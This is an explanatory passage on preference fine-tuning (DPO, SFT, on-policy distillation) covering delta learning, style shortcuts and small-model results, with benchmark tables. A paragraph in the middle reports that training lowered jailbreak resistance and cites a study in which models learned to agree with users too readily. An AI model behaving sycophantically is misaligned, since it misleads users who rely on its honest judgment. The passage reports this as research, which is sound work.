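Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tried SFT and DPO on data that looked useless. They started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and removed every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Even the chosen answers that remained came from models weaker than the two they then trained, both already post-trained. They trained one copy of each model with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the pairs. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, truthfulness, coding and instruction following.

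| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models worse, as expected when imitating weaker writers. The 8B model's score on IFEval, a test with checkable instructions such as word limits, fell from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO raised the models' average scores by only 1.2 and 0.6 points, so the gap between DPO and SFT is the firmer result, at 5.0 points for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when both are worse than what it could write itself.

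In a toy experiment, they also defined "quality" as the number of bold section headings in an answer. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with exact numbers of headings, then trained copies of the same model on those answers.

| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
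| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section answers lowered the model's section count toward three. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised the count a lot, although no answer in that dataset had more than three. Two controls showed that DPO on such text doesn't always add sections, since the count fell when the team reversed the labels and barely moved when both answers had three. SFT on nine-section answers gave one odd result, because pure imitation should have stopped near nine.

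The 81.1 is also a failure, since the model puts nearly every word in bold in the paper's sample answer. A pair in which an answer with three headings beats one with two teaches the model to add headings, but not when to stop. The formula for the DPO optimum doesn't set a limit either, because it covers only answers that occur in the data. None of those had 80 headings, so the network extrapolated. A team that wants somewhat warmer answers should therefore include some pairs in which an overly warm answer loses.

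The effect on general quality was much weaker. Geng and colleagues trained the 8B Llama to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so no training answer was better than what it could already write. The 8B model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

### Matching Tülu 3 with pairs from small models

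The larger test used the Tülu 3 recipe. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate every rejected one. They therefore labeled the pairs by model size, without a judge. When GPT-4o later relabeled the pairs, its labels matched theirs 80.5 percent of the time.

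The starting checkpoint averaged 57.2 across eleven benchmarks. DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs raised this to 63.0, and DPO on the cheap pairs raised it to 63.4. The 0.4-point lead means little, especially as the team picked the best of five random seeds, but it is remarkable that the cheap pairs matched the expensive ones. The recipe also worked on a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0. Its developers' own preference data raised it to 54.8.

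Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the Tülu checkpoint on average, but it was much better at math. It scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with the checkpoint's 31.2. The trained model's rise to 42.6 may therefore have come from learning from a model that was better at math. IFEval gives clearer evidence that training on a weaker model's responses can help, because Qwen scored only 64.0 and the trained model still rose from 71.3 to 78.6.

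To see what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The benefit grew with the average gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. Two datasets, which paired the 72B model's answers with the 32B or 14B model's, made the student worse. In both cases, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell along with that of the rejected ones. The team suspects that DPO was pushing down answers much better than the student's own. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning tasks with checkable answers and finds that a wider quality gap explains the gains outside the training domain.

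### Why a difference between two weak teachers can help, and when it misleads

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. Each model is a vector θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the true vector θ*. Training a student θ<sub>0</sub> to prefer the labels of teacher θ<sub>c</sub> to those of a worse teacher θ<sub>r</sub> moves it, on average, along the difference between the two:

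$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}\right),$$

where λ grows with the length of training. Suppose the student is right 80 percent of the time and the teachers 70 and 60 percent. The cosines of the teachers' angles with the truth are then about 0.59 and 0.31. Subtracting one teacher from the other leaves a component of 0.28 that points toward the truth, whereas imitating either teacher would pull the student toward something worse than itself.

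The difference also contains both teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, randomly drawn errors rarely align with the student's own, so a moderate amount of training does more good than harm. In this example, at least 90 percent of such teacher pairs improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

Real models don't err at random. They have habits, and Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how those habits can swamp the signal. Suppose the larger model uses headings in a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of its answers and the smaller one in a share *p*<sub>r</sub>. Someone who sees only the headings can then pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

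$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

Suppose one model writes all the chosen responses and uses headings in 90 percent of them, while another writes all the rejected responses and uses headings in 30 percent. Picking the response with headings, and guessing when both or neither have them, would then identify the chosen response about 80 percent of the time. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by learning to favor headings, and collecting more pairs from the same two models won't remove this shortcut.

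Their experiments seriously challenge the recipe of taking every pair from the same two models. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on one set of prompts. With the original pairs, which came from many models and an AI judge, all six improved their average benchmark score. With pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three got worse and the rest gained much less or nothing. For a seventh model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data raised the average score of 38.75 by 4.80 points, while single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 on average. The models also learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more accurately on the single-pair data, without getting better at the benchmarks, which is consistent with their learning a shortcut.

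It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues avoided this. Length may be part of the reason, since the chosen answer was longer in 82 percent of the Qwen3 pairs but slightly shorter on average in Geng's best dataset. But the answers in pairs from OLMo 2 models were almost the same length, and training on them still gave poor results. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the case against style is indirect. When they drew answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of four students improved more, though far less than with the judge's rankings.

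A model can pick up unwanted traits in the same way. In Geng's main experiment, the Tülu model's average on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.2 to 85.5, with most of the loss in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The 3B Qwen model, which wrote the preferred answers, was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, which wrote the rejected ones, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this caused the drop. The original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the average, to 87.3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that a model can learn to agree with users too readily from pairs unrelated to agreement.

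### When a strong model can write the answers

A team with access to a strong model can use it to write answers as well as judge them. Zephyr's gains from DPO are hard to interpret because its ratings came from a better model than its demonstrations did, so DPO also gave it access to the better model's knowledge.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared using GPT-4 to judge answers with using it to write demonstrations. They trained several pretrained models, including Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the first method, they used SFT to train a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the prompts. For the remaining prompts, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-3.5's, and they used DPO to train the model on these comparisons.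 In the second method, they used only SFT, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then judged the finished models on AlpacaEval.

Training on GPT-4's feedback improved most models that had first been fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, some by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this two-stage training for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations for the first stage, training on its feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude wrote the demonstrations and gave the feedback.

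Sharma and colleagues conclude from this that AI feedback needs two conditions to produce a substantial gain. The judge must be more capable than the teacher that wrote the demonstrations, and the pretrained model must be strong enough to benefit. To test the second condition, they swapped the preference data of two students and found that the win rate depended far more on the student than on the data. Llama 7B reached 45.0 percent with pairs built from its own answers and 47.6 percent with pairs built from Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B reached 71.1 percent with its own pairs and 68.5 percent with Llama 7B's.

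A simulation by Sharma and colleagues with 100 possible answers suggests why the teacher matters so much. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating 500,000 teacher answers worked better than preference training on 500,000 labeled pairs of the student's answers. Although the labels were based on the true rewards, the pairs contained almost no excellent answers, so preference training had little to reinforce. If the student had sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile, preference training could have made it better than the teacher.

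GPT-4 was both the teacher and the final judge, so its bias toward models distilled from it may have inflated the results of the model that imitated it. Sharma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to AI feedback. Judging is easier than writing, so people who write short or mediocre demonstrations may still give useful comparisons.

Two later results seem to support the opposite conclusion. In Geng and colleagues' sweep over Qwen models, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model helped the Tülu checkpoint more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its model family, further SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered the model's score on every benchmark, while DPO that paired the same answers with ones from Qwen3-0.6B produced strong gains in mathematics and code.

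The models' different starting points probably explain most of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues' student models had been trained only on pretraining text or a weak teacher's answers, so GPT-4's demonstrations were new to them. The Tülu and Olmo checkpoints had already been trained to imitate strong answers, and the Olmo team conjectures that Qwen3-32B's answers were weaker than those its model had learned from earlier. Neither the Tülu nor the Olmo result repeats the 2024 test with current models, because neither compares a judge's feedback with SFT on the judge's own answers. Together, the experiments still support using the best available demonstrations first, then comparisons once imitation stops helping.

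### Having the teacher grade every token

A strong teacher can also grade the student's own writing, a method called on-policy distillation. The student answers a prompt. The teacher then reads that answer and computes how probable it would have found each token, given the text before it. Writing *y*<sub><*k*</sub> for the tokens before position *k*, the score for a token is

$$A_k = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

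The score is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative scores, and the student then generates new answers. The average total score over the student's answers is the negative of the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so raising this average moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

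In the example from the previous section, the student had just written "That sounds" and gave "stressful" a probability of 0.3, "worrying" 0.4 and "boring" 0.1. Suppose the teacher gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.001. Then "stressful" would score +0.69 if the student wrote it, "worrying" −0.29 and "boring" −4.6. The teacher's probabilities separate the harmless synonym from the tactless word, which a single demonstration couldn't do.

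Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report, gives an example of scoring that locates the error within an answer. A 4B student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher model's scores penalized the phrases that led the student astray, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it. A preference judgment would have marked down the whole answer without locating the error.

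SFT on a teacher's answers trains the student only on text the teacher wrote. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a situation no demonstration covered, which can lead to further errors. On-policy distillation trains the student on exactly those situations. It also takes little compute per answer, because the small model writes the answer and the teacher processes it in a single pass.

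The method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model with open weights but not always from a commercial service. Its simplest form also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) addresses distillation between model families that divide text differently.

### Results for small models in 2025 and 2026

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) brought the method wide attention. Alibaba's Qwen team put its largest models through four stages of post-training but distilled the small ones from them, which took about a tenth of the GPU hours. The team also compared distillation with reinforcement learning for the 8B model, testing both on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems.

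| Training of the 8B model | AIME'24 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0 | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

The hours leave out the cost of producing the teacher, so the saving is real only for a team that already has one.

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce this result. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60 percent on AIME'24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70. The lab estimates that SFT alone would have needed 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70 percent, but it extrapolated this estimate from a trend line.

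Its second experiment is closer to what a small company might do. After further training on a mixture of internal documents and chat data, Qwen3-8B answered 36 percent of questions about the company, up from 18, but its IFEval score fell from 85 to 79. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts. IFEval recovered to 83, and the share of company questions answered rose to 41 percent. So a teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student, as long as it still has the behavior the student lost.

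A model with a higher benchmark score isn't necessarily a better teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model two teachers in turn: a copy of the student that had since improved through reinforcement learning, and a 7B model from the same family that was slightly better at mathematics. The student closed more than 80 percent of its gap to the small teacher but didn't improve with the 7B teacher. In a reverse test, with the improved 1.5B model as the student, training with the 7B teacher undid the gains from reinforcement learning.

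Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must reason similarly enough to the student and have learned something that the student's training didn't cover. The 7B model didn't meet the second condition because it had learned from the same data as the student. A mismatch in reasoning style is easier to fix. A 1.7B student ended up clearly better when the team ran SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation than when they used on-policy distillation alone.

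Training works less well with long answers. Li and colleagues got their best results when they limited answers to 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or more, training became unstable late in the run. The teacher's judgment also became less useful as the student's text grew. When the teacher took over a solution after 1,000 tokens, it was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student, but after 16,000 tokens its advantage was only 2 points.

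*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports another instability. On logic puzzles, a 0.6B student improved at first, then collapsed midway through training and never caught up with its teacher. A modified version of the method avoided the collapse. On AIME'24, it raised a 1.7B student from 10 percent to above 41 percent in 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached only about 25 percent in the same number. The teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so here too that training had to be done first.

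These experiments compare on-policy distillation with SFT and reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, so they don't show whether it beats DPO at tone or helpfulness. The method also trains the student to imitate the teacher's faults. If customers find the teacher long-winded, the student will learn the same habit, and preference comparisons are the natural way to correct it. A team can also combine the teacher's scores with another reward, as LMSYS (2026) describes for the training software Miles.

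### Making the choice

A small trial can often settle whether comparisons will add anything. The team starts from its best SFT checkpoint and trains two copies on the same prompts, one with SFT on the chosen answers and one with DPO on the pairs. It then compares both with the original checkpoint on new prompts. If an AI model supplied the preferences, the team should also train a third copy with SFT on answers written by that model, because this control changed the conclusion in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. Geng and colleagues report that DPO on 100,000 pairs takes 4 to 6 hours for an 8B model on one server with H100 GPUs, and SFT on the same number of answers takes 2 to 4 hours.

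One failed run doesn't prove that comparisons are useless, because the training setup may have caused the failure. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO run on the Olmo 3 pairs that left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. When the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among those subnetworks, DPO preserved the model's reasoning and made its answers more helpful.

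The table gives a starting plan based on the evidence and is meant to be read from the top. The second row is based on Thinking Machines' point that reinforcement learning can only strengthen a strategy if the model already succeeds some of the time. The last row is based on experiments by Swamy and colleagues, in which learning to judge summaries before learning to write them stopped helping when the summaries were cut to two words.

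| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model already fluent in the required format? | Keep the checkpoint and go to the next row. | Run SFT on demonstrations first. Zephyr's poor score after DPO without SFT shows the risk of skipping this. |
| Can a program check the answer? | Use the program to discard wrong demonstrations. If the model sometimes succeeds, use reinforcement learning with the program as the reward. Keep comparisons for qualities the program can't check, such as tone. | Plan for a person or an AI judge, and use the next two rows to decide what to buy. |
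| Is a strong teacher available? | Run SFT on its answers, then consider on-policy distillation if its token probabilities are available. Add comparisons if a better judge still finds faults, or if users dislike something the teacher does. | Try comparisons early. Even weak answers can help if one is clearly better, but check that style doesn't give away the label. |
| Is a good answer easier to recognize than to write? | Collect comparisons once further SFT stops helping. | Spend the money on more or better demonstrations, as for short labels and form fields. |

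## What changes when the model is small

At 7 to 8 billion parameters, DPO after SFT usually brings a modest gain. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained SFT versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of five public preference datasets, using the same settings, and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. The best dataset, the one behind Tülu 3, raised Llama's average from 50.1 to 54.0 and Qwen's from 56.6 to 59.6. The least useful dataset added less than half a point to either model. The gains also varied a lot by benchmark. They were 8 and 10 points on IFEval but only about 1 point on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge.

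Smaller models can gain as much from preference fine-tuning as larger ones. The 1B OLMo 2 model that Curci and colleagues trained on ordinary preference pairs improved by 4.8 points on average, and Stiennon and colleagues' preference-tuned 1.3B summarizer beat a much larger model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In other experiments with models below 3 billion parameters, preference fine-tuning brought almost no gain or worked less well than SFT. But these experiments also differ in their tasks, starting models and sources of preference pairs, so model size may not explain the weaker results.

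### Grade-school mathematics at four sizes

The most direct test of size is Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The models could already follow instructions. SFT used the dataset's worked solutions to 7,473 problems, and the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the same problems. Li also tried SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length, and online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new solutions during training. The scores are percentages of test problems solved.

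| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SFT beat DPO by 5 points at 1.5B parameters but lost to it by more than 7 points at 7B, while SimPO rose from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B. Li concludes that the ranking of methods depends on model size, and recommends SFT over preference methods for models up to 1.5B and SimPO for models of 7B or larger.

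The 3B column is a reason for caution, because the untrained 3B model scored lower than the 0.5B one. Li's main scores use strict matching, which counts an answer only if it appears in the prescribed form. Flexible matching also accepts a number elsewhere in the output, and it gave the untrained 3B model 62.9 percent. Li's first set of runs gives these scores under flexible matching:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
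|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 62.9 | not reported |
| SFT | 55.6 | 44.3 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 42.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.1 | 40.6 | 81.0 |

At 3B, SFT and DPO raised the strict score while the flexible score fell by about 20 points. At 7B, switching from strict to flexible matching shrinks SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 points to 0.7, so nearly all of that lead came from answer format. DPO's lead over SFT shrinks only from 7.4 points to 4.7, and SFT's lead at 1.5B remains. Format therefore explains the dip at 3B and most of SimPO's rise, but only part of the reversal between SFT and DPO. Flexible matching also makes mistakes. SimPO lost almost 5 points under it at 7B, presumably because the software sometimes picked up a number other than the final answer.

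The training data may explain much of what remains. SFT used correct solutions from an outside source, while DPO used only answers the model could produce. The 1.5B model failed most problems, so the outside solutions contained a lot that it couldn't do. The 7B model already solved three quarters of the problems and had much less to learn by imitation, as did the model that Geng and colleagues fine-tuned on answers weaker than its own. If this is right, what matters is how good the demonstrations are relative to the model, and a 1.5B model that was already strong at the task might behave like Li's 7B model.

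The 7B results also rest on less evidence than they appear to. A software fault kept the training data in the same order whatever random seed Li set, so repeated runs at 7B were identical. Li fixed the fault and reran the 1.5B models with three seeds, and the ranking stayed the same. At 3B, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.5 and 12.4, a gap as large as the one between SFT and DPO at that size. The 7B models also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3B, but this is weak evidence because the scores there depend heavily on format.

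These results all concern a task with right answers. When Li gave the 1.5B models harder competition problems, the methods scored within 0.54 points of one another, and their averages on three general tests of reasoning and common sense were within 0.47 points. The experiments don't cover tone, helpfulness or instruction following, which people usually collect preference comparisons to improve.

### When the comparison only repeats the label

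*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) reports almost no difference between methods when training GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. SFT reached 89.87 percent accuracy, DPO without SFT reached 89.46 percent, and SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05 percent. Adding DPO after SFT increased the number of correct answers by about 73 on the development set of 40,430 examples. Feng and Yang ran each setup once and chose the best checkpoint using those same examples, and they don't treat the differences as statistically significant.

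The design left DPO little room to add anything. In each pair the chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the other one. Let *z* be the model's raw score for the correct label minus its raw score for the wrong one. With only two labels, the probability of the correct one is σ(*z*), so the two losses for one example are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

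where *z*<sub>ref</sub> is the same difference under the reference model. Both losses fall as *z* rises. In the version of the DPO loss that Feng and Yang print, which leaves out the reference model, the two are identical when beta is 1. Anyone who knows the right label also knows the wrong one, so the pair, unlike a pair of written answers, adds no information to the demonstration.

The result therefore doesn't show whether a model of this size benefits from comparisons in general. It does suggest that, for classification with a short list of labels, adding labeled examples is much more worthwhile than adding a preference stage. When Feng and Yang increased the training set from 2,830 examples to 28,300 and then 283,000, accuracy rose from 78.7 to 83.9 and then 88.7 percent.

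### Four possible causes of a small gain

Preference fine-tuning may do little for a small model for at least four reasons, which need different remedies. The model may lack the facts that good answers require. Its initial samples may be so poor that none are worth reinforcing. It may be too small to represent what the judge rewards. Or the developers may have taken their training settings from a larger model. A team can often tell these causes apart by running small tests on its own checkpoint.

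| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Put the relevant facts in the prompt and see whether the answers become correct. | Supply documents with each question, or use a larger model. |
| Weak starting fluency | Sample many answers per prompt and count how many are usable at all. | Run more SFT before collecting comparisons. |
| Too little capacity for the judge's criteria | Train a small and a large reward model on the same pairs and compare their accuracy on new pairs. | Simplify the criteria, or use a larger model. |
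| Settings copied from a larger model | Train with a few learning rates and values of beta and see how much the result changes. | Choose the settings at the size to be deployed. |

### Missing knowledge

The clearest case is *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model of 100 million parameters from scratch on general web text, then on medical text, and then with SFT on exam questions. For DPO, it paired the correct option of each question with each of the wrong ones. Before DPO, the log-probability of a correct option exceeded that of a wrong one by 0.10 on average, and afterwards by 0.54. (This is the plain difference, without beta or a reference model.) But accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams on which guessing would score 25 percent, rose only from 33.9 to 34.9 percent.

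When the gap widened from 0.10 to 0.54, the correct option went from about 1.1 times as probable as a wrong one to only about 1.7 times. Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first, so it doesn't change when the gap widens on questions the model already gets right, or narrows on questions it still gets wrong. The DPO loss on held-out MedMCQA questions fell to 0.661, slightly below the 0.693 of a model with no preference. On this measure, the trained model gave the right order a probability of about 52 percent.

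Each training pair reveals the right answer to its own question, but the test questions ask for other facts, which the model needs to have learned elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues have some evidence that it hadn't learned them. During the stage on medical text, the model became much better at predicting such text, and its perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step) fell from 27.3 to 13.6. But its accuracy on medical exam questions hardly changed over most of that stage.

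The average across four benchmarks rose from 37.0 to 38.4 after DPO. About half of that gain came from medical questions in MMLU, where the results table shows a rise from 29.7 to 32.4 but the text describes a slight decline. Rahman and colleagues attribute the weak recall to the model's size. They didn't train a larger model on the same data, so the modest amount of pretraining text, about 30 billion tokens, could be partly responsible.

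The 7B and 8B models that Djuhera and colleagues trained also gained little on MMLU. Preference comparisons seem to add few facts to a model of any size, and this limits small models more because they start with fewer facts.

### Weak starting fluency

A method that reinforces a model's own good answers works only if the model produces some. Li's results fit this. Reinforcement learning did slightly worse than SFT at 0.5B and cost 46 times as much, but it was the best method at 1.5B. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solved enough problems for training to build on its successes.

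The algorithm sampled four solutions per problem and scored each one relative to the other three, so the model learned nothing from a problem when all four were wrong. The 0.5B model initially solved 19.6 percent of problems. If every problem were equally hard, it would fail all four attempts on roughly 42 percent of them. The 1.5B model initially solved 31.2 percent, so it would fail all four on roughly 22 percent. Real problems vary in difficulty, which raises both figures.

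At 0.5B parameters, DPO tied with SFT even though its preference pairs came from the weak starting model's own attempts. DPO only needs one answer in each pair to be better than the other, and a model that solves one problem in five can produce many right and wrong answers to pair.

The apparent gain from training also depends on how fluent the starting model is. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained SmolLM2 models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with RDPO, a version of DPO that also uses how much better a judge rated the chosen answer than the rejected one. At all three sizes, the trained model's win rate against its starting model was above 90 percent. Viano and colleagues note that higher win rates are possible at these sizes than at 7B or 8B.

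This doesn't show that small models benefit more from comparisons. The SmolLM2 models had only been pretrained, while the 7B and 8B models had also been through SFT. Almost any training on good answers should improve a model that has only been pretrained. Viano and colleagues didn't include a model trained with SFT alone, which would have shown how much of the gain imitation could provide. They also reported results from the epoch (pass over the data) with the highest win rate, which somewhat inflates every method's results.

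However, DPO made little difference to three small models that were already competent assistants. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026), it changed the MT-Bench score of SmolLM3-3B from 4.84 to 4.70, that of Llama-3.2-3B from 6.33 to 6.45, and that of Qwen3-4B from 7.35 to 7.39. The test has only 80 questions, so these changes are too small to be meaningful. The developers had already post-trained all three models, which probably left little for another public preference dataset to correct.

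### Capacity to represent the judge's criteria

A model might also gain little because the judge's standard is too subtle for it. A good test of this would use a standard that no answer key contains, as Ando and Harada (2026) did in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. They showed people two sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one needed a citation more. People favored, for example, medical claims and sentences with numbers. Ando and Harada then trained five models with DPO on 1,206 of these judgments and tested them on 1,288 others.

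The reported results are relative changes. The last column below applies each change to the model's agreement with people before training. The values in that column are approximate because the earlier figures cover the whole dataset.

| Model | Agreement before DPO (%) | Relative change (%) | Approximate agreement after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 50.0 | +11.8 | 56 |
| Llama 3B | 56.3 | +9.1 | 61 |
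| Llama 70B | 61.6 | −1.6 | 61 |
| Mistral Small | 57.3 | −0.2 | 57 |
| Mistral Large | 59.6 | +9.7 | 65 |

Llama 1B, the smallest model, gained the most from preference training, and Llama 70B fell slightly. The gains did not consistently shrink with model size, since Mistral Large gained more than Llama 3B. With 1,288 test pairs, the sampling error is about 1.4 points, so the 1-point fall at 70B may be due to chance. Llama 1B also had the most room to improve because it started at chance accuracy. Ando and Harada suspect that small models often pick an option by its position, and some of the gain may come from DPO correcting that bias.

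Still, a 1-billion-parameter model learned something about a fairly vague human preference from 1,206 examples. After training, it agreed with people about as often as the 3B model had before training. It is unclear whether more data would have let it catch up with the trained 3B model. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because only one person judged each pair and people may well disagree with one another.

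Sinha and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using the models' internal activations at the end of each answer. The probe partly succeeded even before preference training. DPO didn't make the answers easier for the probe to distinguish, and in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B it made them harder. At 3 to 4 billion parameters, the models seem to hold some information about what the judge rewards that DPO doesn't turn into better answers. But the probe may have picked up something as simple as length, so this is only weak evidence that the models represent quality.

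Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model could pick the best summary nearly as well as a much larger one, which also suggests that recognizing good answers takes little capacity. Writing them may take more, but none of these experiments tests that. Limited capacity has the least direct support of the four causes, particularly for models below 1 billion parameters, which neither the citation study nor the probes covered.

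### Settings copied from larger models

The evidence on training settings is much stronger. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with the same nine combinations of learning rate and beta, and ranked the combinations at each size by the quality of the model's chat answers. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed. The rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, as did those at 4B, 8B and 14B, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 between them. Every correlation between one of the two smaller models and one of the three larger ones was negative, down to −0.72, so settings that worked well for the larger models tended to work badly for the smaller ones.

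Badly chosen settings can leave a model worse than it was before preference fine-tuning. At 4B, where the team tried additional settings, the best DPO setting improved on the SFT checkpoint by 176 Elo points (a rating computed from wins and losses), a win rate of 73 percent. The worst setting was 295 points below the best, which put it about 119 points below the SFT checkpoint and means it would win only about a third of comparisons with it. On a combined score from eleven benchmarks, the combination of settings that was best at 1.7B was the worst of the nine at 4B, even though the two models are next to each other in size.

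There is no simple rule for scaling the settings with model size either. The preferred learning rate rose from 0.6B to 1.7B, then fell as models grew to 14B. Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the disagreement between sizes is probably chance. The measurements at 0.6B are also doubtful. When a second AI judge scored the same answers, its ranking of the nine combinations had a correlation of −0.27 with the first judge's, compared with at least 0.90 at every larger size. The answers may have been too similar for either judge to tell apart reliably. A 0.6B model is therefore a poor stand-in for choosing a larger model's settings, and its own settings need to be tested by something other than a single judge.

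Viano and colleagues had to retune as well. They found that the best settings for SmolLM2 could be very different from those at 7B and 8B, and this was true of every method they tried. RDPO has a setting β<sub>1</sub> that controls how much training trusts the ratings. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\Delta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_r\right),$$

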